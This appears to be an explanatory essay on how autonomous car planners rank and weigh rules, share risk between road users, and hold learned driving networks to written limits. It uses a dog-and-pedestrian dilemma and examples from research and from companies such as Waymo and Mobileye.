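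Each rule in a rulebook has a measure of how badly a path breaks it. For a collision with a person, the measure might be the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body, so a slower collision counts as a smaller violation. The designer then ranks some rules above others. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a more important rule that it breaks less badly.

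Censi and colleagues give the example of a car approaching an obstacle in its lane. Higher rules take priority, and the two side by side are unranked:

```
              Get past the obstacle
               /                \
   Stay in the lane      Keep clear of the obstacle
               \                /
               Take a short path
```

Under the rulebook, squeezing past an obstacle within the lane and crossing the lane boundary to leave more room are both better than stopping, but neither is ranked above the other. When Censi and colleagues ranked clearance above lane keeping on nuTonomy's research car, the planner crossed the boundary. When they reversed the order, it stayed in the lane.

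A rulebook for the dog case might put people first, with animals and property below them and neither ranked above the other. The car would brake to protect the pedestrian. If it had to either hit the dog or scrape a parked car, the rulebook wouldn't determine which to do until somebody added a priority. Germany's Ethics Commission would rank the dog above the parked car.

Designers can complete a rulebook by ranking two unranked rules, combining rules of equal rank into a single weighted score, or adding a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a preference the rulebook has already settled. A regulator could therefore publish the highest-ranked rules, and manufacturers could fill in the rest without undermining them. Combining rules lets designers weigh costs within the ranking. For example, they could trade comfort against tyre wear at one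 level without trading either against a rule about people.

The gaps in the ranking are useful in a regulation but not in a moving car, which has to take one path. If the software takes the first acceptable path it finds, the choice depends on an arbitrary detail of the code. Developers at nuTonomy resolved the ambiguities until they had a complete order.

A complete order can still favour the company. In another test, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, when it was too late to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic.

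Ranking by fault resembles Gerdes's duty of care, but it would also suit a designer who wanted to minimise payouts, since fault often determines who pays. Under a strict ranking, the car would accept a fast collision that was someone else's fault to avoid a gentle one that was its own fault.

In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for cars that drove themselves in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals". They cautioned that the functions they described didn't necessarily represent the company's current or future products.

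### Making a strict ranking workable

Planning software usually applies a strict ranking by solving one optimization problem per rule. It finds the best score on the top rule, keeps only the paths that achieve it, then finds the best score among those paths on the next rule, and so on. This becomes slow when there are many rules.

A strict ranking also lets a trivial difference on a higher-ranked rule outweigh a large difference on a lower-ranked one. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a planner with a strict ranking chooses violations of 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower over violations of 3.006 and 2.

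Halder and colleagues solve both problems by sorting violations into levels. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or 1 km/h might fall into the same level, while exceeding it by 10 km/h would fall into a higher one. The software then combines the levels into a single binary number, with the digits for the most important rule first.

In one example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle, and the rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane. A path that briefly leaves the lane to get past the vehicle has levels 0, 1 and 1, which combine into the number 011. A path that stays in the lane but makes little progress has levels 0, 5 and 0, or 050. One that collides has levels 1, 4 and 0, or 140. The planner picks the first path because 011 is the lowest number.

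This is a weighted sum, with weights of 100, 10 and 1, that reproduces a strict ranking of the levels. No digit can exceed 9, so violations of lower rules can never add up to one step on a higher rule. Torc's violations have no such cap and can be as small as the software can measure, so its much larger weights still don't guarantee a strict ranking.

Grouping risks into levels also helps in the case of the dog and the van. Suppose braking gently carries a three-in-a-million risk of injuring someone and braking hard carries four in a million. If both risks fall into the same level, they tie, and the planner brakes hard to save the dog. Comparing levels also can't produce a circular ranking. But a boundary at ten in a million would put risks of 9.9 and 10.1 in a million into different levels, and that tiny difference would then outweigh the dog's life.

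Halder and colleagues use this planner as a fallback when the car can't find a path that satisfies every rule. Because the chosen path breaks a rule, they want a safety operator or an automatic checker to approve it first. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. A remote operator might have time to approve driving around a broken-down lorry, but not swerving around a dog 15 m ahead.

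Rankings become harder to compute when other vehicles have their own. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) models traffic as a game between vehicles with ranked preferences. It reports that the computation required has limited the use of these preferences in real-time systems, and proposes an approximate method that may be fast enough to be practical.

### Sharing risk between road users

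These rankings don't determine how to divide a small risk between a passenger and a cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner designed to do this. For each possible path, the planner estimates every road user's risk as an expected harm, with severity scored from 0 to 1. It gets the probabilities from a neural network that predicts where others will move.

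The harm estimate comes from a statistical model of US crash records and depends partly on how abruptly a collision changes someone's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

Δ*v*ₐ = *m*ᵦ ÷ (*m*ₐ + *m*ᵦ) × √(*v*ₐ² + *v*ᵦ² − 2*v*ₐ*v*ᵦ cos *α*)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 36 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. The model ignores age, gender and damage to property. It also covers only harm to people, so the dog's death would add nothing to the risk.

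The planner then sorts the paths into ranked levels of validity. It considers a path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if no path stays within the limit. For example, if overtaking a cyclist would be too risky, the car waits behind. Among valid paths, the planner minimises the sum of the costs for risk, comfort and travel time. If there are no valid paths, it minimises the risk cost alone.

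The risk cost combines four principles:

| Principle | What the planner calculates |
|---|---|
| Minimise overall risk | The average risk to all road users |
| Treat people equally | The average difference in risk between each pair |
| Protect the worst-off | The greatest harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely |
| Consider responsibility | A discount on the risk to people who helped create the danger |

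The planner multiplies the first three by weights and adds them up, then subtracts the responsibility discount. Breaking traffic rules increases a person's discount, so a child who ran into the road would count for less. Drivers of motor vehicles get a small discount even when they follow the rules, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road.

The published formula for the discount seems to contain an error. The average risk is divided by the number of road users, but the discount isn't. With two road users, the average includes 50% of each person's risk. If one of them had a 60% discount, the planner would add 50% of that person's risk and subtract 60%, so it could lower its cost by putting that person in greater danger. Dividing the discount by the number of road users would prevent this.

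The equality principle can also have a perverse effect. Suppose a car with one passenger meets a cyclist. The table gives invented risks for this case, in hundredths. Average risk and equality have equal weight, responsibility is left out, and the worst possible harm is the same on every path.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
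| B | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The planner picks path B, which increases the average risk slightly but shares it more evenly. Many people would accept that, since the car creates most of the danger. But if path B were unavailable, the planner would choose C over A, even though C puts the passenger at more risk without making the cyclist any safer. With two road users, the designer can avoid this by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk.

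Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights when they tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and the researchers built others to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The researchers left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

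Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest risks for each group. Both planners that considered risk made everyone safer than the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish planner, but it considerably reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. They describe this as shifting risk from vulnerable people to the car in a way that helps those people more than it harms the car. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car did.

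The simulated accidents mostly fitted this pattern, but total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. There were few accidents, so that comparison is weak. If the risk results held on real roads, they would undermine the argument that manufacturers must put occupants first to sell cars, because buyers would lose little by choosing the fairer planner. However, the simulation considered only uncertainty about where others would move, not mistakes such as labelling a person as an object.

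A later planner, in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), can switch which road user's perspective it uses when minimising risk. A regulator could use a similar planner to compare how a car that puts its occupants first and a car that puts cyclists first would act in the same scene.

### Who sets the numbers?

| Method | Who sets the ranks and weights | Where its developers tried it |
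|---|---|---|
| MARS | The user | Examples from earlier research |
| Gerdes and Thornton's costs and constraints | Programmers, ideally after open discussion with regulators and road users | Simulations, using algorithms that also ran on test vehicles |
| Torc's four tiers | Its engineers | Simulation |
| Rulebooks | Ideally regulators for safety and liability, and manufacturers for the rest | A research car and nuTonomy's production code |
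| Halder and colleagues' levels | The designers, who also set the boundaries between levels | Numerical experiments |
| Geisslinger and colleagues' risk sharing | Ideally society as a whole, perhaps with different weights for different countries or people | Simulation |

Only nuTonomy reported using its method in production code, and a report from 2019 can't establish what today's robotaxis use.

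Geisslinger and colleagues plan to ask people which weights they prefer. In *Applying AVWEWM to ethical decision-making during autonomous vehicle crashes*, Liu, Luo and Sheng (2024) have already calculated weights from surveys. In one of their dilemmas, 86% of respondents would hit a little girl crossing on a red light to spare an old woman crossing on green. Their model also gives weight to age, which the German rules forbid.

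Censi and colleagues think that governments, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public discussion. This seems right, but a government would have to set some of the numbers as well as the order. If a law put human life first without specifying a maximum acceptable risk, a manufacturer could set the limit at one in a thousand and let its cars weigh any smaller risk to a cyclist against the passenger's time.

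## How can a learned driving system be held to written rules?

Developers can apply written rules to a learned driving system by choosing its training examples, by penalising violations during training, or by checking each path it proposes before the car follows it. Only the check can stop the car from taking a forbidden path, and it fails if the car has misperceived the scene.

### Can rules guide a neural network?

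Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, worries that trolley cases suit only top-down designs, because they assume that someone makes an explicit decision, perhaps from a general principle. Engineers increasingly rely on neural networks, so philosophers may be producing answers that engineers can't use. Keeling turns this worry into what he calls the Impossible Deliberation Argument. In outline:

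1. Answers based on trolley cases are explicit rules for the car to apply in a collision.
2. A car controlled by a neural network doesn't decide by applying explicit rules.
3. So the car can't decide in accordance with those answers.

Keeling thinks this rules out formulas meant to run inside the car. The philosopher Derek Leben, for example, proposed that a car compare everyone's chances of survival and choose the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. A network has no step at which it would apply Leben's formula, and the car seldom has that information anyway.

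But a principle can explain which actions are right without being the procedure the car follows. Keeling's example is a principle from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Roughly, killing one person may be permissible if the event that kills them also saves a larger number, but not if their death is merely a means of saving the others. Engineers could apply this principle themselves, so the network would never need to. For example, they could reject a simulated car that had learned to slow itself by hitting a cyclist before it reached a crowd.

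Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, also apply moral principles to the design rather than to the single emergency. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible but disagree about how much of the training data should be unavoidable crashes. Suppose a fleet trained on ordinary driving has 100 such crashes a year, averaging two deaths each. Training on more crashes might reduce the average to 1.5 deaths but make ordinary driving slightly worse, so that the fleet has 140 crashes. Deaths would then rise from 200 to 210. A principle of saving the most lives would favour the original training, even if it produced a car that sometimes hit the larger group.

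Basl and Behrends present this trade-off only as a possibility, and a separate component for emergencies might avoid it. Separate components also weaken the argument's second premise, because a car can contain both a neural network and other software that applies rules to the network's output.

### Choosing the examples

A developer who trains a car on unfiltered recordings will teach it human faults. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to yield to pedestrians varied with age, race and income. Seeamber and Badea (2023), in *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent*, propose filtering a machine's examples in three stages:

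1. A group selects people of good character for the machine to learn from.
2. Designers keep only the actions that obey rules set in advance.
3. A review board considers the foreseeable consequences and removes unacceptable actions.

For a car, the group might pick drivers with long safety records, the designers might delete recordings of speeding, and the board might delete recordings of legal manoeuvres that nearly caused a crash. The machine then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the goals behind the remaining behaviour.

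Seeamber and Badea haven't built such a system, and filtering has two weaknesses for cars. It makes rare events even rarer in the training data. If 20% of 1,000 recorded encounters with dogs involve the chosen drivers, and two later stages each keep 90% of the recordings that reach them, only 162 remain. Deleting bad examples also doesn't teach the network that they are bad. If the filter removes every recording of a driver swerving towards a pedestrian, the network has no example of this to copy, but it isn't trained to avoid it either.

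Seeamber and Badea also want machines to notify a board of people when moral considerations conflict, but in the dog case the board would have no time to help.

### Penalising broken rules

In reinforcement learning, the designer can subtract points whenever the simulated car breaks a rule. This has an advantage over applying the rule on the road, because the simulator records exactly where everyone is. It can penalise the car for endangering a child even when the car's software has misclassified the child as a dog.

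However, a car trained with a penalty will learn to break the rule whenever doing so earns more points than the penalty takes away. The designer can make the penalty enormous, but this has little effect if the situation rarely occurs in training.

Because the trained network contains no readable copy of the rule, developers have to test whether the car obeys it. If the car never breaks the rule in *n* independent tests, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three million simulated emergencies without a violation would suggest a rate below one in a million, provided the simulations resemble real emergencies.

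Road testing takes longer. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* cites a calculation that an automated car would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it has fatal crashes less often than human drivers. A major software change could make some of those miles irrelevant.

### Learning the order of the rules

A developer could instead write the rules and learn only their order. Suppose the rules are to avoid endangering people, avoid hitting animals and avoid braking hard. People compare pairs of manoeuvres, with these invented results:

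| Choice | Ratings | Majority view |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a dog or endanger a person | 40 | 34 would hit the dog |
| Brake hard or hit a dog | 40 | 36 would brake hard |
| Brake hard or endanger a person | 20 | 19 would brake hard |

Three rules have six possible orders. A computer can try all six and keep the one that matches the most ratings. Here that order is people, then animals, then comfort, which matches 89 of the 100 ratings. Ten rules have about 3.6 million possible orders, so the computer might need a quicker search.

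The learned order is short enough for a regulator to read. If the raters were mostly devoted pet owners and the order put animals first, anyone could see the problem and reject it. *Specifying Agent Ethics* suggests that a machine learning such an order from its users could recheck it against standard scenarios and flag preferences that seem to conflict with ordinary ethics. The dog case would make a good test scenario.

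A learned order has the same problem with tiny risks as any other strict ranking. The developer could address this by asking about several levels of risk and using the ratings to choose a threshold as well as an order.

### Checking each path

A car can also use a network to generate possible paths and separate software to reject any that break a written limit. If the network's top-ranked path is rejected, the car takes another that passes. If none passes, it needs a fallback, such as braking in its lane.

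The best-known set of limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, published in 2017. Its main formula gives the minimum safe distance behind another vehicle:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*c*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* is the speed of the vehicle ahead and *t* is the car's response time. The car might accelerate at up to *a* before it responds, and then it brakes at *b* or harder. The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than *c*. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

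Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), *t* is 0.3 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 5 m/s² and *c* is 8 m/s².

- The car covers up to 4.3 m before it brakes, by which time it may be going 14.5 m/s.
- It then needs 21.0 m to stop.
- The vehicle ahead needs 12.1 m to stop.

The safe distance is 4.3 + 21.0 − 12.1 = 13.2 m. If the gap falls below that, the car must brake. As long as the assumptions hold, it can't run into the vehicle ahead.

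The assumptions don't always hold. If the vehicle ahead hits a fallen tree and stops almost instantly, the car needs a gap of about 25 m. Choosing the numbers also involves a moral judgement. If the designer assumed that other vehicles brake at no more than 6 m/s², the required gap would fall to about 9 m. A manufacturer could use this assumption to make its cars faster in traffic, at some risk to other people, and still truthfully say that they follow RSS.

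RSS doesn't rank people and animals. If the designer applied its distance formula to animals, it would require the car to brake in the dog case. RSS also requires a car to avoid a collision when it can do so without causing another, but someone has to decide whether a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian rules out a swerve. If the limit on that chance were 1%, the checker would reject the swerve and the car would brake.

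How much a checker helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the network. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 emergencies and the checker misses 1% of dangerous paths. If their errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in a million emergencies. If both rely on perception software that has failed to detect a pedestrian, the checker may approve every dangerous path the network proposes.

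### What have companies built?

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned driver that trains in simulation through rewards or penalties for its actions. Another model, the Critic, looks for bad driving, and a separate "validation layer" in the car verifies the paths the driver proposes. Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that deadly incidents involving pets had prompted the company to publish this account.

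Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the validation layer, which it calls a "hard backstop", checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer itself uses AI techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it isn't simply a list of written rules. Waymo also describes the layer as independent, but according to the 2025 post, the same part of the model generates both the paths and signals for validating them. Some errors could therefore affect both the paths and their validation. Neither post mentions animals or gives the sizes of the training penalties.

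In a purely end-to-end driving system, one network turns sensor data into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such systems didn't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Thirumalai gave no figures for the comparison, and Axios points out that stricter standards would favour Waymo's long head start.

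Waymo's low crash rates are measured for the whole system, so they don't show how many crashes the validation layer prevents. To show that, the company would have to publish how often the layer rejects a path, and how often simulation shows that the rejected path would have hit someone.

Mobileye also combines learning with written limits. Its *Driving the physical AI evolution* lists "mathematical safety models" alongside a "learned driving policy", and its *Physical AI* describes dividing driving into components such as sensing, planning and acting, each with at least one model of its own. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, the company uses RSS to deal with planning errors, such as misreading another driver's intentions. It also wants a transparent boundary between reasonable and unreasonable risks, which the formula's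 numbers provide.

In January 2026 Mobileye announced a slower reasoning layer that can change the planner's priorities while the planner continues to compute paths in real time (Schwiger, 2026, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*). Mobileye doesn't treat the slower layer as safety-critical, which makes sense only if the limits on the planner still apply after its priorities change. In May 2026 Mobileye announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for cars that drive themselves under specified conditions (Mobileye, *AV Safety*). Certification provides outside scrutiny of a design but doesn't measure how the cars perform.

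The chip company Nvidia supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Software Debuts in All-New Mercedes-Benz CLA*, the company describes an end-to-end AI system that does the main driving while a conventional safety system runs in parallel as a guardrail. The CLA received a top safety score, partly for features that help avoid crashes. This is encouraging, but the score doesn't show how well the conventional system corrects the learned one.

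Axios groups Tesla with the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, but this short description doesn't establish that their cars lack safety checks. Software can check a path regardless of how a network produced it. If a network outputs only steering and pedal commands, the software can still predict where they will take the car and check that path.

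### Goodall's plan from 2014

The idea of letting a car learn within written limits is older than these systems. In 2014, Noah Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* proposed introducing ethics into cars in three phases.

Under the rational rules approach, developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would agree on public rules, such as preferring property damage to injury and injury to death. A measure of harm would settle cases the rules left open. If the rules conflicted or didn't apply, the car would "brake and evade".

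A neural network would learn from simulations and recordings of crashes and near-crashes. People would score the possible actions without the time pressure of a real emergency. The original rules would still limit the network's actions, and it would mainly handle cases they didn't cover.

**Explanations.** Software would extract understandable rules from the network and express them in natural language, so that people could find and correct its mistakes.

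Goodall compares holding a learned driving system to written rules to bringing up a child, whose parents enforce limits while it learns to reason for itself. In the case involving a dog and a pedestrian, the rules would require the car to brake if the dog counted as property. If the designers had forgotten to include animals in the rules, the instruction to brake and evade would be ambiguous, because evading the dog would mean swerving towards the pedestrian.

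Companies have done only part of what the plan proposed. They adopted machine learning without first agreeing on a public ranking of harms, although German law now provides part of one. Waymo's validation layer resembles the boundaries in the second phase, but the limits Waymo describes concern physics and traffic law, not whom or what to hit when a collision is unavoidable. The company accounts above don't describe people scoring crashes by how ethical the outcomes are.

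The third phase has barely begun. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* describes Alpamayo 1, an Nvidia model for researchers that takes in video and shows its reasoning. But according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion*, Nvidia uses Alpamayo models to train the production software instead of running them in the car, so a car could learn to drive like Alpamayo without being able to explain its decisions. Written reasoning may also misrepresent how a model decides, as Mayne and colleagues found when they swapped the men and women in a crash dilemma. Goodall wanted to extract rules from the network itself, which is harder than training a model to write plausible explanations.

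### A separate function for ethics

*Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2024) proposes another hybrid. Neural networks would recognise objects and predict their movements. A symbolic layer, which reasons with explicit facts and rules, would plan the car's path using an "ethical goal function" that scores each option. Developers could then improve the car's technical abilities while regulators supervised its goals.

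The goal function would follow "augmented utilitarianism", which aims to minimise harm while taking into account who acts, what they do, the outcome, and how people experience it. Members of the public would rank characteristics such as physical damage, psychological damage, legality, moral responsibility and damage to the vehicle, in both high-risk and low-risk situations. They could also suggest missing characteristics, and regulators would check the results against the law.

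Gros and colleagues criticise the Moral Machine for not letting participants add their own considerations, which their method would allow. In the dog case, for example, someone could point out that the list has no entry for harm to animals.

However, they haven't tested the goal function in a car or a simulator. They also don't explain how to turn rankings into numbers. If people rank physical damage above legality, it isn't clear whether the car may cross a solid line to reduce someone's risk of injury by one in a million. It also isn't clear how a car would estimate psychological damage in the second before a crash. They cite a planner that combines explicit knowledge about traffic with predictions of movement. Other researchers tested that planner in 309 simulated variations of four situations. Those tests support the idea of a symbolic layer but not this ethical function.

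Their case against purely learned systems is also uneven. Their example is GAIA-1, a Wayve model with more than nine billion parameters, trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London. But they describe GAIA-1 as a model that predicts and generates video, so its design is weak evidence of how Wayve's cars choose a path. They also state that virtue ethics, by definition, can't apply to neural networks. Seeamber and Badea's first stage suggests a way around this, since the people who provide the examples can have good character even if the network can't.

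### What can people verify?

In *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher distinguish checking that software applies its rules correctly from checking that the rules are the right ones. If the rules are explicit, engineers can often check that the software applies them correctly by model checking, in which a computer explores every possible run of a simplified model.

One of their tests used a robot component that chose between tasks according to Asimov's laws. They gave it every possible comparison between two or three tasks and confirmed that it broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or second. Another test used an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing, with rules that prioritized people, then animals, then the aircraft, then other property. They used model checking to confirm, for example, that it would land on a public road only if no empty field was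 available. A car with the same ranking would hit the dog if its software classified swerving as a danger to a person.

No computer could test a network on every possible camera image. Even a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions. Engineers can prove properties of some networks under limited conditions, but for a whole driving system they depend heavily on testing.

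The other check, whether the rules are right, can fail even when the software is simple. Dennis and Fisher programmed a smart home to evacuate people during a fire. One of its rules prohibited using anything bad as a means to something good. Because lights consume electricity, the designers had given them a value of −1, compared with +10 for people being safe. At night, people needed the lights to find their way out, so the rule prohibited turning them on and the home didn't evacuate anyone. A car with that rule might not brake hard for a pedestrian because hard braking jolts the passengers.

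The designs above allow different checks and treat the dog case differently:

| Design | What people can verify | Dog case |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered examples | Which recordings the developer used | Probably brakes if the chosen drivers did, but without any guarantee |
| Penalties in training | The penalties, and how often the car breaks rules in tests | Brakes if the penalty for endangering people is large enough and such cases are common enough in training |
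| Learned order of rules | The order, and whether the planner applies it | Brakes if the raters put people first |
| Check on each path | The limits, and whether the checker enforces them | Brakes if the car detects the pedestrian and the limit prohibits a 10% risk |
| Gros and colleagues' goal function | The scores and the symbolic reasoning, once someone specifies them | Depends on the scores for harm to people and animals |

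A developer can combine several of these methods. For example, training penalties could make dangerous proposals rare, and a checker could reject most of those that remain.

Even a perfect checker leaves the network free to choose among the permitted paths. In the earlier example of a car passing a cyclist at 50 km/h, a limit of 50 cyclist deaths per billion passes would allow both the narrow gap and the wide one. A network that had learned to favor the car's occupants would pass with the narrow gap, and the checker would approve it every time. Goodall warned in 2014 that investigators might discover this kind of bias only by studying crashes over many years.
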